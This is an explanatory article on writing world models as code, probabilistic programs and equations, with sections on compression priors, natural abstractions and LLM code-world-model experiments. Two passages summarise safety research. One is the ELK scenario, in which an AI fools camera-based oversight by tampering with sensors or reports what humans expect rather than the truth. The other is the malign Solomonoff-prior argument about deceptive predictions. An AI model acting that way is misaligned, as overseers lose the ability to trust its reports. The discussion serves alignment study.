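# World models written as code, probabilistic programs and equations: a readable alternative to neural networks

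## What it means to write a world model as a program

A world model is anything that predicts what happens next in an environment, given its current state and an action. The environment may be a board game, a website, a kitchen or the atmosphere. Engineers build world models mainly for planning. A machine tries out sequences of actions inside the model and compares the predicted results before it acts.

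The vocabulary comes from control theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. A *state* is a complete description of the environment at one moment. An *action* is something the agent (the machine making the choices) can do. A *transition function* maps a state and an action to the next state or, if chance is involved, to a probability for each possible next state. An *observation* is what the agent's sensors detect, which can leave out much of the state. For example, a card player sees one hand but not the deck.

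Most learned world models today store the transition function in the weights of a neural network. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's predictions match recorded experience. The network then computes each prediction in one pass through those numbers. DreamerV3, a well-known example, learns from raw pixels and plans well. But *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) points out that the dynamics in such models stay implicit, so when a prediction is wrong, there is no written law to read or edit.

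A world model can instead store its transition function as code. Large language models have made this far easier because they can write the code. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, distinguish two approaches by where the transition is computed. The language model can predict the next state itself, in its forward pass, or it can write a program that predicts it. WorldCoder (2024) takes the second approach, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that once the Python is written, planning needs no further calls to the language model.

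### A room with a key and a door

Take a room with a key on the table and a door that may or may not be locked. The door is old, and even when unlocked it sticks one time in ten. A complete world model of the room fits in a few lines of Python:

```python
from random import random

def step(state, action):
    s = dict(state)                    # work on a copy
    if action == "take_key":
        s["has_key"] = True
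    elif action == "turn_key" and s["has_key"]:
        s["locked"] = False
    elif action == "push_door" and not s["locked"]:
        if random() < 0.9:             # sticks one time in ten
            s["door_open"] = True
    return s

def observe(state):
    return {"has_key": state["has_key"],
            "door_open": state["door_open"]}
```

The state consists of three named variables: `has_key`, `locked` and `door_open`. The transition function is `step`, and each of its branches is a rule that a reader can check against the room. The call to `random()` makes a random choice, so the same push from the same state can end in two ways. The function `observe` leaves out `locked` because nobody can see a lock's position from across a room. If someone oils the hinges, changing 0.9 to 0.99 updates the model. Making the same correction to a neural network would normally require collecting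 new records and retraining, which might disturb other predictions.

Since the agent cannot see the lock, it needs a *belief*, which in this field means a probability for each possible state. Bayes' rule gives the update after an action and an observation, here in the form that Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, use:

new belief in s′ ∝ P(observation | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, action) × old belief in s

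The agent runs every possible present state forward through the transition function, weights each result by how well it explains the observation, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Suppose the last person out leaves the door unlocked four times in five. The agent pushes the door, and it stays shut.

| Next state | Before looking | After seeing the door shut |
|---|---|---|
| unlocked, open | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0 |
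| unlocked, shut (stuck) | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.28 ≈ 0.29 |
| locked, shut | 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.28 ≈ 0.71 |

One failed push raises the probability that the door is locked from 20 to 71 per cent, and a second raises it to 96 per cent. By then a sensible planner goes for the key. In larger worlds there are too many states to list, so programs approximate the same sum with a *particle filter*, which runs a few hundred or thousand sampled states forward and keeps those that agree with the sensor readings.

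### Code, probabilistic programs and equations

Researchers write such models in three overlapping forms. A *code world model* is an executable program, usually in Python and usually written by a language model. The term comes from *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024). In that paper, Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues asked a language model for a Python class with a `step` function much like the one above, which returns the next state, the reward, and whether the episode is over. They assumed worlds without chance or hidden information. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) dropped both assumptions in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* to cover card games. Their programs have separate functions for legal moves, transitions, observations, rewards and the end of the game. Every function is deterministic, and an extra player called "chance" deals the cards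 and rolls the dice. In their scheme, this player would decide whether the door sticks.

Meta's *CWM* (2025), short for Code World Model, is a language model with 32 billion parameters, trained in part on records of what happens to a Python program's variables as each line executes. The name can be confusing, because CWM is a neural network that predicts how code behaves, not a program that predicts how a world behaves.

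A *probabilistic program*, such as the door program, makes random choices, so running it defines a probability distribution, which one can then condition on data. Languages such as Pyro let the programmer name each random choice, and they provide algorithms for inference. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a textbook problem as an example. A tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agent may listen before choosing. The observation function is a few lines of code with one random choice, in which the agent hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85.

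Equations are the most compact of the three forms. For a cart of mass m under a push of force F, the rule "new velocity = old velocity + (F/m) × time step" is a transition function with one state variable, one action and one constant. *Symbolic regression* is the search for a formula that fits data, including both its structure and its constants. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2025) treats each measurement as the formula's value plus random noise. This makes the equation a probability model as well, so the same scoring rule can be used for all three forms.

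### The score

Many programs will fit any given set of records, including absurd ones that simply list what happened. The usual way to choose among them is to trade fit against length:

P(program | data) ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | program)

The first factor is a prior that favours short programs, and the second is higher for programs that make the data more probable. The negative base-2 logarithm of their product is the *description length*, which is the number of bits needed to write down the model plus the number needed to encode the data given the model. The most probable program is therefore the one that compresses the data best. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) proves that, among programs that reproduce the same data exactly, each bit beyond the length of the shortest one halves the posterior probability, up to a constant factor.

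A more detailed program scores better only once the detail saves more bits in encoding the data than it adds to the program. Suppose a cruder version of the door program above gives an unlocked door an even chance of opening or sticking, and that writing the constant 0.9 makes the detailed version ten bits longer. After ten pushes, with the door sticking once, the crude program needs 10 bits to encode the results and the detailed one needs 4.7. The saving of 5.3 bits is less than the ten extra bits, so the score favours the crude program by a factor of about 26. After fifty pushes, with the door sticking five times, the figures are 50 bits and 23.4, and the score favours the detailed program by a factor of roughly 96,000.

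Guimerà and Sales-Pardo show that the penalty for complexity has a mathematical basis. Averaging a formula's fit over all values of its constants produces a penalty for each constant equal to half the logarithm of the number of data points. They also show that the prior, which favors shorter formulas, stays fixed while the data term grows with every measurement. The prior therefore matters when data are scarce and stops mattering when there are enough data, unless it has ruled out the true formula altogether.

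Few methods use the score unmodified. *MADIL* (2025), a system for solving the abstract grid puzzles of the ARC benchmark, explicitly adds the two lengths. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo replace raw length with a prior based on how often each mathematical operator appears in a collection of published formulas. Systems built on language models mostly compute only the data term, and often only roughly. Dainese and colleagues count the share of recorded transitions that the program reproduces. Curtis and colleagues count the share to which the program gives any probability above zero, so a program in which a door sticks one time in ten can score the same as one in which it sticks nine times in ten. In these systems the language model supplies the prior implicitly, because it proposes some programs readily and others almost never. Length also depends on the language used to measure it.

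### Why labelled variables are attractive

Much of the interest in readable world models comes from a problem described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper imagines an AI that operates the locks and machinery of a vault to protect a diamond. A trained predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. A search procedure then picks the actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. It could pick a plan that makes the footage look good without protecting the diamond, for example by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation, and the problem is how to extract that information.

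The obvious remedy is to train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "is the diamond still in the room?", using cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that this can produce two different kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* looks up the relevant facts in the predictor's internal variables and puts them into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. If the people labelling the easy cases make no mistakes, both reporters score perfectly in training. Their answers differ only in the cases that matter, where the footage is misleading.

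Translation would be easy if the predictor described the world as people do. A model's *ontology* is the set of objects, properties and relations it uses to describe the world, and an *ontology mismatch* arises when these differ from the concepts people use. In a mild mismatch, the predictor might record what occupies each point in space while a person thinks "the diamond is in the robber's bag", and a simple loop over the points converts one description into the other. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the most accurate model has no counterpart to "diamond" or "robber".

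A program with labelled variables seems to avoid these problems. Anyone who wants to know whether the door is locked can print the variable `locked`. This requires no trained reporter, so there is no risk of training a human simulator by mistake. Some safety proposals, including the "Scientist AI" of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), rely on an explicit world model partly for reasons like this.

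A world model written in a readable form can still be hard to interpret. Christiano and colleagues assume in their main test case that the predictor is a Bayes net, an explicit graph of variables and the probabilities that link them, and the difficulty remains. An appendix gives an example based on the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that evolves by three short rules. The predictor uses exactly those rules. The people in the example see only total counts of live cells over large blocks of the grid, and they talk about objects, such as one kind that drifts diagonally and another that flickers in place. Anyone can read the three rules in a minute, but the rules contain no term for any of these objects. To answer a question about an object, somebody has to work out which pattern of cells it corresponds to.

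A model is *inspectable* if people can open, read, run and edit it line by line, whether or not anyone understands the whole. It is *legible* if a person understands it well enough to predict its output and notice when it is wrong. The door program is both, while a ten-million-line simulator is inspectable but may not be legible to anyone. Inspection is still useful in that case. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if aliens gave humanity the source code of its own universe, people might need a few years to match the code to everyday objects, whereas discovering the rules unaided might have taken tens of thousands of years.

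A label also does not guarantee what a variable represents. Suppose a program sets `locked` to true after any failed push. This would fit every record in which the agent then fetched and turned the key, but it would be wrong whenever an unlocked door had merely stuck. The labels usually come from people. Curtis and colleagues and Six and colleagues both supplied the named fields of the state, such as the agent's position and the object it carries, before learning began. When Six and colleagues replaced the class names in their interface with generic identifiers, they detected no effect on the programs that the language model wrote.

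### The claims at stake

Advocates of writing world models as programs claim that such models need less data. An early example is EMPA, the game-playing agent in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), which infers a video game's rules as an explicit theory and learned 90 games nearly as fast as humans do. Six and colleagues started from ten recorded episodes per task and report results competitive with those of DreamerV3 trained on up to 330 times as many episodes. This comparison doesn't count what their language model had already learned about keys and doors from its training text, and performance fell as the researchers withheld information about what things in the environment meant.

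Advocates also claim that people can read these models. Dainese and colleagues call code "interpretable", Six and colleagues call it "auditable", and *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts "verifiable, symbolic simulation" with "opaque latent states". These adjectives describe the format, which people can inspect. Measuring how well people can read the models takes experiments with readers.

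Sceptics claim that programs fail on messy, high-dimensional domains, and several of the approach's practitioners partly agree. Li and colleagues recommend code where the rules are fixed and expressible, as in games and software tools, but see no way to hand-code everyday common sense or the many rare cases of web behaviour. EMPA's rule language could express only what happens when two objects collide, which made it hard to extend beyond simple Atari-style games, according to *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026). General-purpose languages such as Python remove that limit, but they do not make the world's regularities easier to write down. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests how well current frontier models build three-dimensional worlds in code, found substantial gaps between producing programs that run and producing worlds that are physically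 coherent.

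## Whether the simplest accurate program would use human concepts

If the shortest accurate program described the world in terms of human concepts such as doors and locks, a preference for short programs would help people who read the programs as well as people who use them to forecast. The length-based score does not require a program to use such concepts. Whether the shortest one would use them anyway is partly a mathematical question, and the mathematics of shortest programs dates from the 1960s.

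### Shortest programs and Solomonoff's prior

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it:

K(x) = min { length of p : running p prints x }

A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. A string recording a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the string itself. For a world model, the string is the record of everything the sensors have detected.

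In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way of predicting that uses every program, long or short. Imagine feeding a computer a program made of coin flips. The *Solomonoff prior* of x is the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

Each program counts only up to the bit at which its output completes x. To predict the next bit, we compare M(x followed by 0) with M(x followed by 1). *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out the guarantee that makes such mixtures attractive. If a rival predictor has weight w in the mixture, the mixture needs at most −log₂ w more bits than the rival to encode the same record. A rival with weight 2^(−1000) can therefore save at most 1,000 bits compared with the mixture, however long the record grows.

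No computer can carry out the whole sum, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually print something and which will run forever without printing anything. Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains the prediction guarantee, which holds because every candidate has some weight. One can define the same family of priors starting from a distribution other than fair coin flips, and then short programs no longer correspond neatly to high probability. Good prediction alone is therefore a weaker argument for the shortest program than it first appears.

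### The shortest program in which language?

The *invariance theorem*, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each found independently, limits how much the choice of programming language can change the length of the shortest program. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

The proof is that any program in B can run in A if a B interpreter, written in A, is put in front of it. The interpreter has the same length whatever the program, and c is roughly that length. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses Lisp and Python as its two languages and adds that the constant may be large but stops mattering for long enough strings. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov supposed that "reasonable" languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands.

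A difference of hundreds of bits is large, though, because the prior halves a program's weight with every extra bit. A difference of 100 bits changes the weight by a factor of about 10^30. Sterkenburg points out that the order of choosing matters. If someone fixes two languages and then lets the record grow, the difference per symbol shrinks to nothing, but if they fix the record first and then pick the languages, the difference can be as large as they like. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) shows how to create a large difference by adding to an ordinary language one very short command that runs a particular long program. The new language is still general-purpose, and the long program, however absurd, is now one of the shortest. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) concludes that, in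 practice, the constant can dominate the result for short strings.

Which concepts seem simple depends on which ones you start with, as Nelson Goodman illustrated in the 1950s with the word "grue". An emerald is *grue* if it is green and examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before then. "All emeralds are grue" sounds contrived because the definition mentions a date. But people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before 2030, green otherwise) would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and bleen otherwise", which would sound just as contrived to them.

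Suppose "green" takes 5 bits to write in one language and "grue" takes 20, and in the other language the lengths are swapped. The rest of the hypothesis takes the same number of bits either way.

| Language | Cost of "green" | Cost of "grue" | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ours | 5 bits | 20 bits | 2^15 = 32,768 to 1 for green |
| Theirs | 20 bits | 5 bits | 32,768 to 1 for grue |

The invariance theorem holds here with a constant of only 15 bits, but the odds shift by 30 bits because one hypothesis gains the 15 bits that the other loses. Before 2030, evidence cannot change the odds, because both hypotheses predict that every emerald examined will look green. From 2030 on, their predictions differ and the constant soon stops mattering. If an instrument misreads the colour one time in ten, each newly examined emerald that reads as green multiplies the odds for "green" by 9. Five such readings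 multiply them by 59,049, which is enough to make the grue-speakers favour "green" too.

The choice of language therefore matters for cases that the records do not cover, and planners often use world models in such cases. We also can't say whether the simplest program would use human concepts until we specify the language. In Python with its usual libraries, many human concepts already take little code to express.

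### Reasons to expect alien programs

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Christiano and colleagues published by the research group ARC, considers predictors with no concept corresponding to "diamond" or "robber". ARC presents this as part of a plan to solve alignment in the worst case. The argument depends on the assumptions that training rewards accuracy regardless of which concepts a model uses, and that some set of nonhuman concepts predicts at least as well as ours. Under these assumptions, training could produce a model that doesn't use human concepts, but they don't show that this is likely.

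The Game of Life, the report's example of a world whose rules mention no objects, also suggests why a model without human concepts might be shorter. The rules fit in very little code. Mark Xu's 2020 essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* quotes programs of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Adding a definition of a glider, the pattern that drifts diagonally, would lengthen the program without improving its predictions. The idea of a glider is useful to people because it saves time. They can use it to predict where the pattern will be in a thousand steps without updating every cell. Many human concepts are shortcuts of this kind, but neither Kolmogorov complexity nor Solomonoff's prior takes into account how fast a program runs.

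Paul Christiano built a much stranger argument on that indifference to running time, and Xu gives the fullest account of it. Suppose someone uses Solomonoff's prior to predict the readings of a camera on Earth. One candidate program simulates our universe from its beginning and then picks out the camera. Our physics may be short to write down, but specifying one camera in the whole universe takes many bits. Another candidate simulates a different, simpler universe in which intelligent life evolves and spreads. Its inhabitants work out that people elsewhere may be making important decisions with Solomonoff's prior. To influence those decisions, they simulate such people and write the expected camera readings into some easily located part of their own universe. The readings are correct until the moment of decision, and then they change. The program contains only the physics of the other universe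 and a rule for reading its output, with no reference to Earth or the camera. The deception adds nothing to the program's length because the inhabitants came up with it themselves.

Xu acknowledges that these estimates are rough. A Game of Life universe, with a starting pattern and a rule for reading cells, might take 16 bytes to specify. A universe that produces such inhabitants might take between 10 and 1,000 bytes. The observations showing that a decision is important and depends on one particular version of the prior might take a megabyte. If the inhabitants focus on only one universe in a million or a billion, and one decision in a thousand, they gain the equivalent of 30 to 40 bits over a program that treats all cases alike.

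The argument depends on many conditions. Cole Wyeth, who had rejected it, came to think it was not obviously flawed, and listed the conditions in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The other universe must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early and have enormous computing power to spare. Its inhabitants must care about worlds they can never visit. Our own universe must be computable, and we must be able to reason about theirs. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

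A critic in the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* raised a different objection, that the inhabitants cannot observe which feature of their universe the program reads out and, however intelligent they are, cannot guess it better than the true distribution of possibilities allows. Christiano answered that they can write to many places at once and ignore the ones nobody could control. Besides, a camera on Earth is also an arbitrary place to read from, and nobody designed it to be easy to find.

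The scenario seems unlikely for the programs that people write as world models, because a Python function that must return the next state within a second could not simulate a civilisation. One commenter on Wyeth's essay noted that a version of Solomonoff's method with limits on program length and running time keeps analogous guarantees. Another replied that such limits would usually exclude the full physics of our own universe too. That seems right, and it means the limits push the search towards approximations, which include most human concepts.

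In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it predicts every bit correctly. For any predictor p, the proof constructs a sequence that p cannot learn. At each step, a small program runs p on the bits so far and prints the opposite of p's prediction, so p is always wrong. This program consists of p and a few extra lines, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then this sequence, which p cannot learn, must have complexity greater than n, so p's complexity must be at least about n. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, so the bound is nearly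 exact.

In the theorem, the predictor has unlimited data and computing time, but it must learn every sequence in the class, including those built to defeat it. This is a severe requirement, and a world model has only one world to predict. In the same paper, Legg describes one short, fixed predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. After n bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts with the first one whose output matches the bits so far. It can fail only on sequences that are practically impossible to compute. The theorem also concerns only the predictor's length, and something long can still use familiar concepts, as a telephone directory does.

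Legg's short predictor is perhaps a bigger problem for readability than the theorem. Its source code would fit on a page and refer to nothing in the world, because it finds its model of the world while running. A commenter under Wyeth's essay noted that a description of a moderately complicated world can easily be longer than a description of a learning algorithm. A strict preference for short programs might then select a learning algorithm, and a reader who wanted to know whether the door was locked would have to search the algorithm's memory.

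### Reasons to expect familiar ones

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued for the opposite. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that many different minds in the same environment will settle on much the same high-level concepts, because the environment makes some summaries far more useful than others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turned part of this into a theorem in *Natural Latents*.

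They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with hidden variables of their own, called *latents*. Alice's latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ carry no further information about each other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either set of observations is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

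Temperature is their standard example. When a gas has settled in a closed container, measuring either of two well-separated chunks gives the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of molecules in one chunk give almost no further information about those in the other.

The theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob might use that also satisfies mediation. Bob's latent accounts for the whole connection between the two chunks, so it must determine anything they have in common, such as the temperature. The converse also holds. Bob could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his latent, since both satisfy mediation. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's whatever latent he picks, she must be able to recover hers from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

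Exact cases are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also bound the error. In one example, they flip a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and consider which side came up more often in the first batch. This can usually be inferred from the second batch too, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. The bounds get worse as the number of separate observations grows, so for a thousand rolls of a die, they advise treating the first 500 as one observation and the rest as another.

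If many human concepts are natural latents, then an accurate model that explains the same observations must contain the information needed to compute them, whatever vocabulary it uses. This would be reassuring, but it depends on conditions that may not hold. Alice and Bob must already agree in their predictions, whereas the worry about the vault concerns a machine that predicts things its owners cannot. The theorem still applies to any subset of the observations on which the two agree. They must also divide the observations in the same way. Finally, a natural latent may not exist. In the exact case, there must be a quantity that each set of observations determines with certainty and that accounts for all the dependence between them. Temperature comes close to meeting this requirement, but it is unclear whether "robber" or "trust" does.

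For readability, the theorem's biggest gap is that the function it guarantees could be arbitrarily long or slow to compute. Bob's perverse latent, the complete state of one chunk of gas, determines the temperature, but someone reading his program would find a list of molecules and no variable called `temperature`. Wentworth and Lorell give an intuitive reason, which they don't prove, to expect better. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between the observations, so a system short of memory or bandwidth should tend to store it. They also point to evidence that separately trained neural networks develop similar internal representations, though many of those networks learned from text and pictures that people had made.

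A 2025 proposal, *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, connects the hypothesis to program length. The shortest description of the world would never store the same information twice. Anything that many low-level parts have in common would go into a single higher-level variable, and these variables are the natural abstractions. The proposal would measure length in a language people already read, such as Python. If the best description needed an alien language, the program would first have to define that language in Python, and the shortest definition should be a chain of small steps that a patient reader could follow. Including a large neural network would add a lot to the program's length, because every weight would count.

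The proposal argues that good world models can be understood because people understand their own, at least well enough to reason with them. This is its response to the obvious objection that good world models are simply messy. According to a footnote, parts of people's models may be accessible only to intuition.

Taking "shortest" literally also creates a problem. A truly shortest program has almost no pattern left in it, since any pattern would allow a further cut, whereas readable code is full of patterns and padding. Naming a variable `locked` instead of `x` doesn't improve a program's predictions, so a score that penalized every character would eliminate the longer name. Xu gives the example of an invented language called python^10, in which programmers must type every letter of their code ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is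 to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and pass it to `exec`, a command that runs text as code. The proposal expects such tricks, which programmers call code golf, and treats them as a nuisance for engineers to clean up. That may well be right, since a program can track whether the door is locked under any variable name.

### Inventing vocabulary by compression

Goodman's puzzle takes as given how many bits each word needs, but in *library learning* these numbers change with experience. A system solves many problems by writing programs, looks for pieces of code that recur, and turns each useful piece into a named routine that later programs can call. Suppose a piece of code takes 30 bits to write and a call to it takes 5. If the routine is used only once, it increases the total from 30 bits to 35. If it is used ten times, it reduces the total from 300 bits to 80. Concepts are worth naming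 when they are reused, which may be how "green" came to need only 5 bits in our language. But library learning does not solve Goodman's puzzle, since grue-speakers who have seen only emeralds examined before 2030 would have no reason to add "green" to their library.

The best-known system of this kind is DreamCoder, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built to learn from a hundred or so small problems in a domain. It repeats a cycle of three phases. While "awake" it searches for programs that solve the problems, and a neural network suggests where to look. In the first "sleep" phase it chooses the library L that minimises

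length of L + Σ over problems (length of the program written with L + bits to encode the data given the program)

In the second, it trains the network on solutions it has already found and on random programs assembled from the new library.

Choosing the library is harder than finding repeated text, because two programs can use the same idea in different code. DreamCoder's first solutions to "double every number in a list" and "subtract one from every number" looked different. Rewriting each in equivalent forms revealed that they shared the standard routine `map`, which applies an operation to every item in a list. There were about 10^14 possible rewritings, and Ellis and colleagues devised a data structure that can represent them all in minutes.

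In later rounds, DreamCoder built new routines from earlier ones. It learned to filter a list, then to find the largest number, then the nth largest, and finally to sort by taking the nth largest for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. With these routines, sorting takes five function calls. The same program written in the starting language takes 32 calls and is close to unreadable, and the team estimated that blind search would need more than 10^72 years to find it.

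The physics experiment bears most directly on human concepts. Ellis and colleagues took 60 laws and identities from revision sheets for two American exams and gave DreamCoder numerical examples of each. Its starting language had arithmetic and a few list-processing routines, such as `map` and `fold` (which combines the items of a list into one result), but no vectors or forces. After eight cycles it had learned 93 per cent of the formulas. Along the way it invented vector addition, the length of a vector and the inner product, and then a general template for inverse-square laws, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

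This striking result shows that compression can recover a vocabulary that physicists find natural. It is less clear how much it shows about the world, because physicists had already chosen the quantities, such as mass, charge and distance, and had written many of the laws in terms of vectors. Compressing sixty such formulas was therefore likely to recover vectors. The same caution applies to DreamCoder's routines for drawing polygons and spirals and for building arches and staircases, since people had designed the pictures and towers it learned from.

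In another test, the team gave DreamCoder a handful of operations from the Lisp of 1959, a basic form of recursion, and 20 beginners' programming exercises. DreamCoder solved them all and rebuilt much of the standard toolkit of functional programming, beginning with `fold` and its opposite, `unfold`. This took about a year of processor time, spread over 64 processors. Ellis and colleagues concluded that starting from so little is unlikely to be the best approach, and they recommend building in rich human-made resources. This also helps legibility, because people already share the concepts that engineers build in.

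However, compression does not name the routines it finds. DreamCoder's researchers recognised vector addition by reading the code. In LILO, a 2024 successor, Gabriel Grand and colleagues had a language model write programs, used a faster algorithm called Stitch to extract the shared routines, and then had the language model name and document each one. The documentation also improved performance by helping the language model interpret and reuse the routines.

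### What proofs leave to experiment

No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity, so for a rich set of records nobody can find the simplest program, read it, and be sure that no shorter one exists. Any experiment examines only the programs that one search procedure found, in one starting language, within one budget. Whether those programs use human concepts may be the better question for practical purposes, since they are the ones people would have to read. The answer could depend more on how a language model names and structures code than on any theorem about shortest programs.

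Proofs can show that the shortest programs in two languages differ in length by at most a constant, but researchers have to measure how big that constant is for the languages and worlds they care about. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also makes a philosophical worry testable, because researchers can check in data whether separate parts of a record reveal a common quantity that explains their connection. They can use library learning to test directly how much the starting vocabulary matters. DreamCoder reached vector algebra from one set of primitives. Running it again from a deliberately awkward set, like the grue-speaker's vocabulary, would show whether the two libraries converge and how many records that takes.

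## Experiments in simulated worlds where language models write the dynamics as code

Most experiments in which language models write world models as code take place in games and other simulated worlds, where researchers can count every action and know the true rules. The procedure varies little. An agent tries some actions and records each *transition* (the state before, the action and the state after). A language model reads a sample of these records and writes a program. The computer then reruns the recorded actions through the program and compares the program's predictions with what happened, a check called *replay verification*. If they differ, the language model receives the error and revises the code. A separate planning algorithm uses the program to choose actions.

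### One program, repaired until it fits

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that starts without a model and takes at least ten random actions. GPT-4 then writes two Python functions, one for transitions and one for rewards. If the functions fail to reproduce a recorded transition, GPT-4 receives the code and the failure and tries again, up to 50 times.

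Each attempt adds another draft, and the agent has to decide which draft to revise next. Each draft has an unknown chance that revising it will produce a program that fits every record. For a draft that reproduces a share h of the records, the agent's initial estimate of this chance is a Beta(1 + 5h, 1 + 5(1 − h)) distribution. The agent draws a random number from each draft's distribution and revises the draft with the highest draw. Each failed revision adds one to the second parameter of that draft's distribution. A draft that reproduces 60 per cent of the records starts with an average chance of 4/7, and one failed revision lowers it to 1/2, the starting average for a draft that reproduces 50 per cent.

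If the agent has never received a reward, a program in which nothing earns a reward will fit the records. Tang and colleagues therefore added the requirement that, under the model, some sequence of actions from the starting state must reach the goal and earn a reward. Suppose the instruction is to open a door with a key, and the agent has not yet found the key. GPT-4 might write a reward function that gives a reward for touching the key. This function is wrong, but planning with it takes the agent to the key, and what happens there helps correct it. The requirement also handles new instructions, because a goal that the reward function doesn't cover triggers a rewrite.

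The team tested the agent on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and on Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and balls. In Sokoban, the agent built a working model from its first 50 actions, and the model also worked on levels with more boxes. Building it took about 400,000 GPT-4 tokens, input and output combined, or $15. Deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn the two-box version. The agent still failed on levels with five or more boxes, which the team attributes to the planner rather than the model. The reward requirement made little difference in Sokoban, where rewards are frequent. In the harder Minigrid worlds, an agent without experience from earlier tasks needed the requirement to succeed.

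Dainese and colleagues search over partial programs as well as complete ones. Their method, GIF-MCTS, adapts *Monte Carlo tree search*, which grows a tree of options and mostly explores branches that have scored well while still sampling neglected ones. Each node holds the opening lines of a program. In a *generate* step, the language model completes the program, and the first two new lines become part of the next node. In an *improve* step, the model receives the whole program and one transition that the program predicted wrongly. In a *fix* step, the model receives a program that crashed and the error message. Crashed programs get up to three repair attempts and a temporary score, so that one typing error does not end a promising branch.

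The team tried this on 18 standard control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to controlling a simulated humanoid. For most tasks they recorded ten episodes of at most 100 steps, half from random play and half from mediocre play. The language model also received a text description adapted from each task's documentation. Accuracy is the average share of correct predictions for the next state, the reward and whether the episode ends. The return is scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is the same planner using the real environment as its model.

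| GPT-4 Turbo, ten calls per task | Accuracy, discrete actions | Return, discrete actions | Accuracy, continuous actions | Return, continuous actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIF-MCTS | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| WorldCoder's method | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The kind of task mattered far more than the search method. Programs did well when an action was a choice, such as left or right, and badly when it was a quantity, such as the torque on a joint. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, but Six and colleagues had similar trouble with newer ones in preliminary pole-balancing trials in 2026. Some of their programs integrated the equations of motion sensibly, which suggests that the language model could find the right form of the rule and that the difficulty was in fitting its constants.

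### Many small programs, multiplied together

A single program also becomes hard to write as a world gets richer. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with ladders, ropes and moving skulls, WorldCoder's method produced fewer than 100 lines of code, which predicted that the player could fly. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, made this comparison and proposed splitting the model into hundreds of small programs called *experts*. One expert might make the player die on touching a skull. Another might set the player's horizontal speed when the action is "left" and the player is on a platform. The model multiplies their predictions:

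P(next observation | history) ∝ Π pᵢ(next observation | history)^θᵢ

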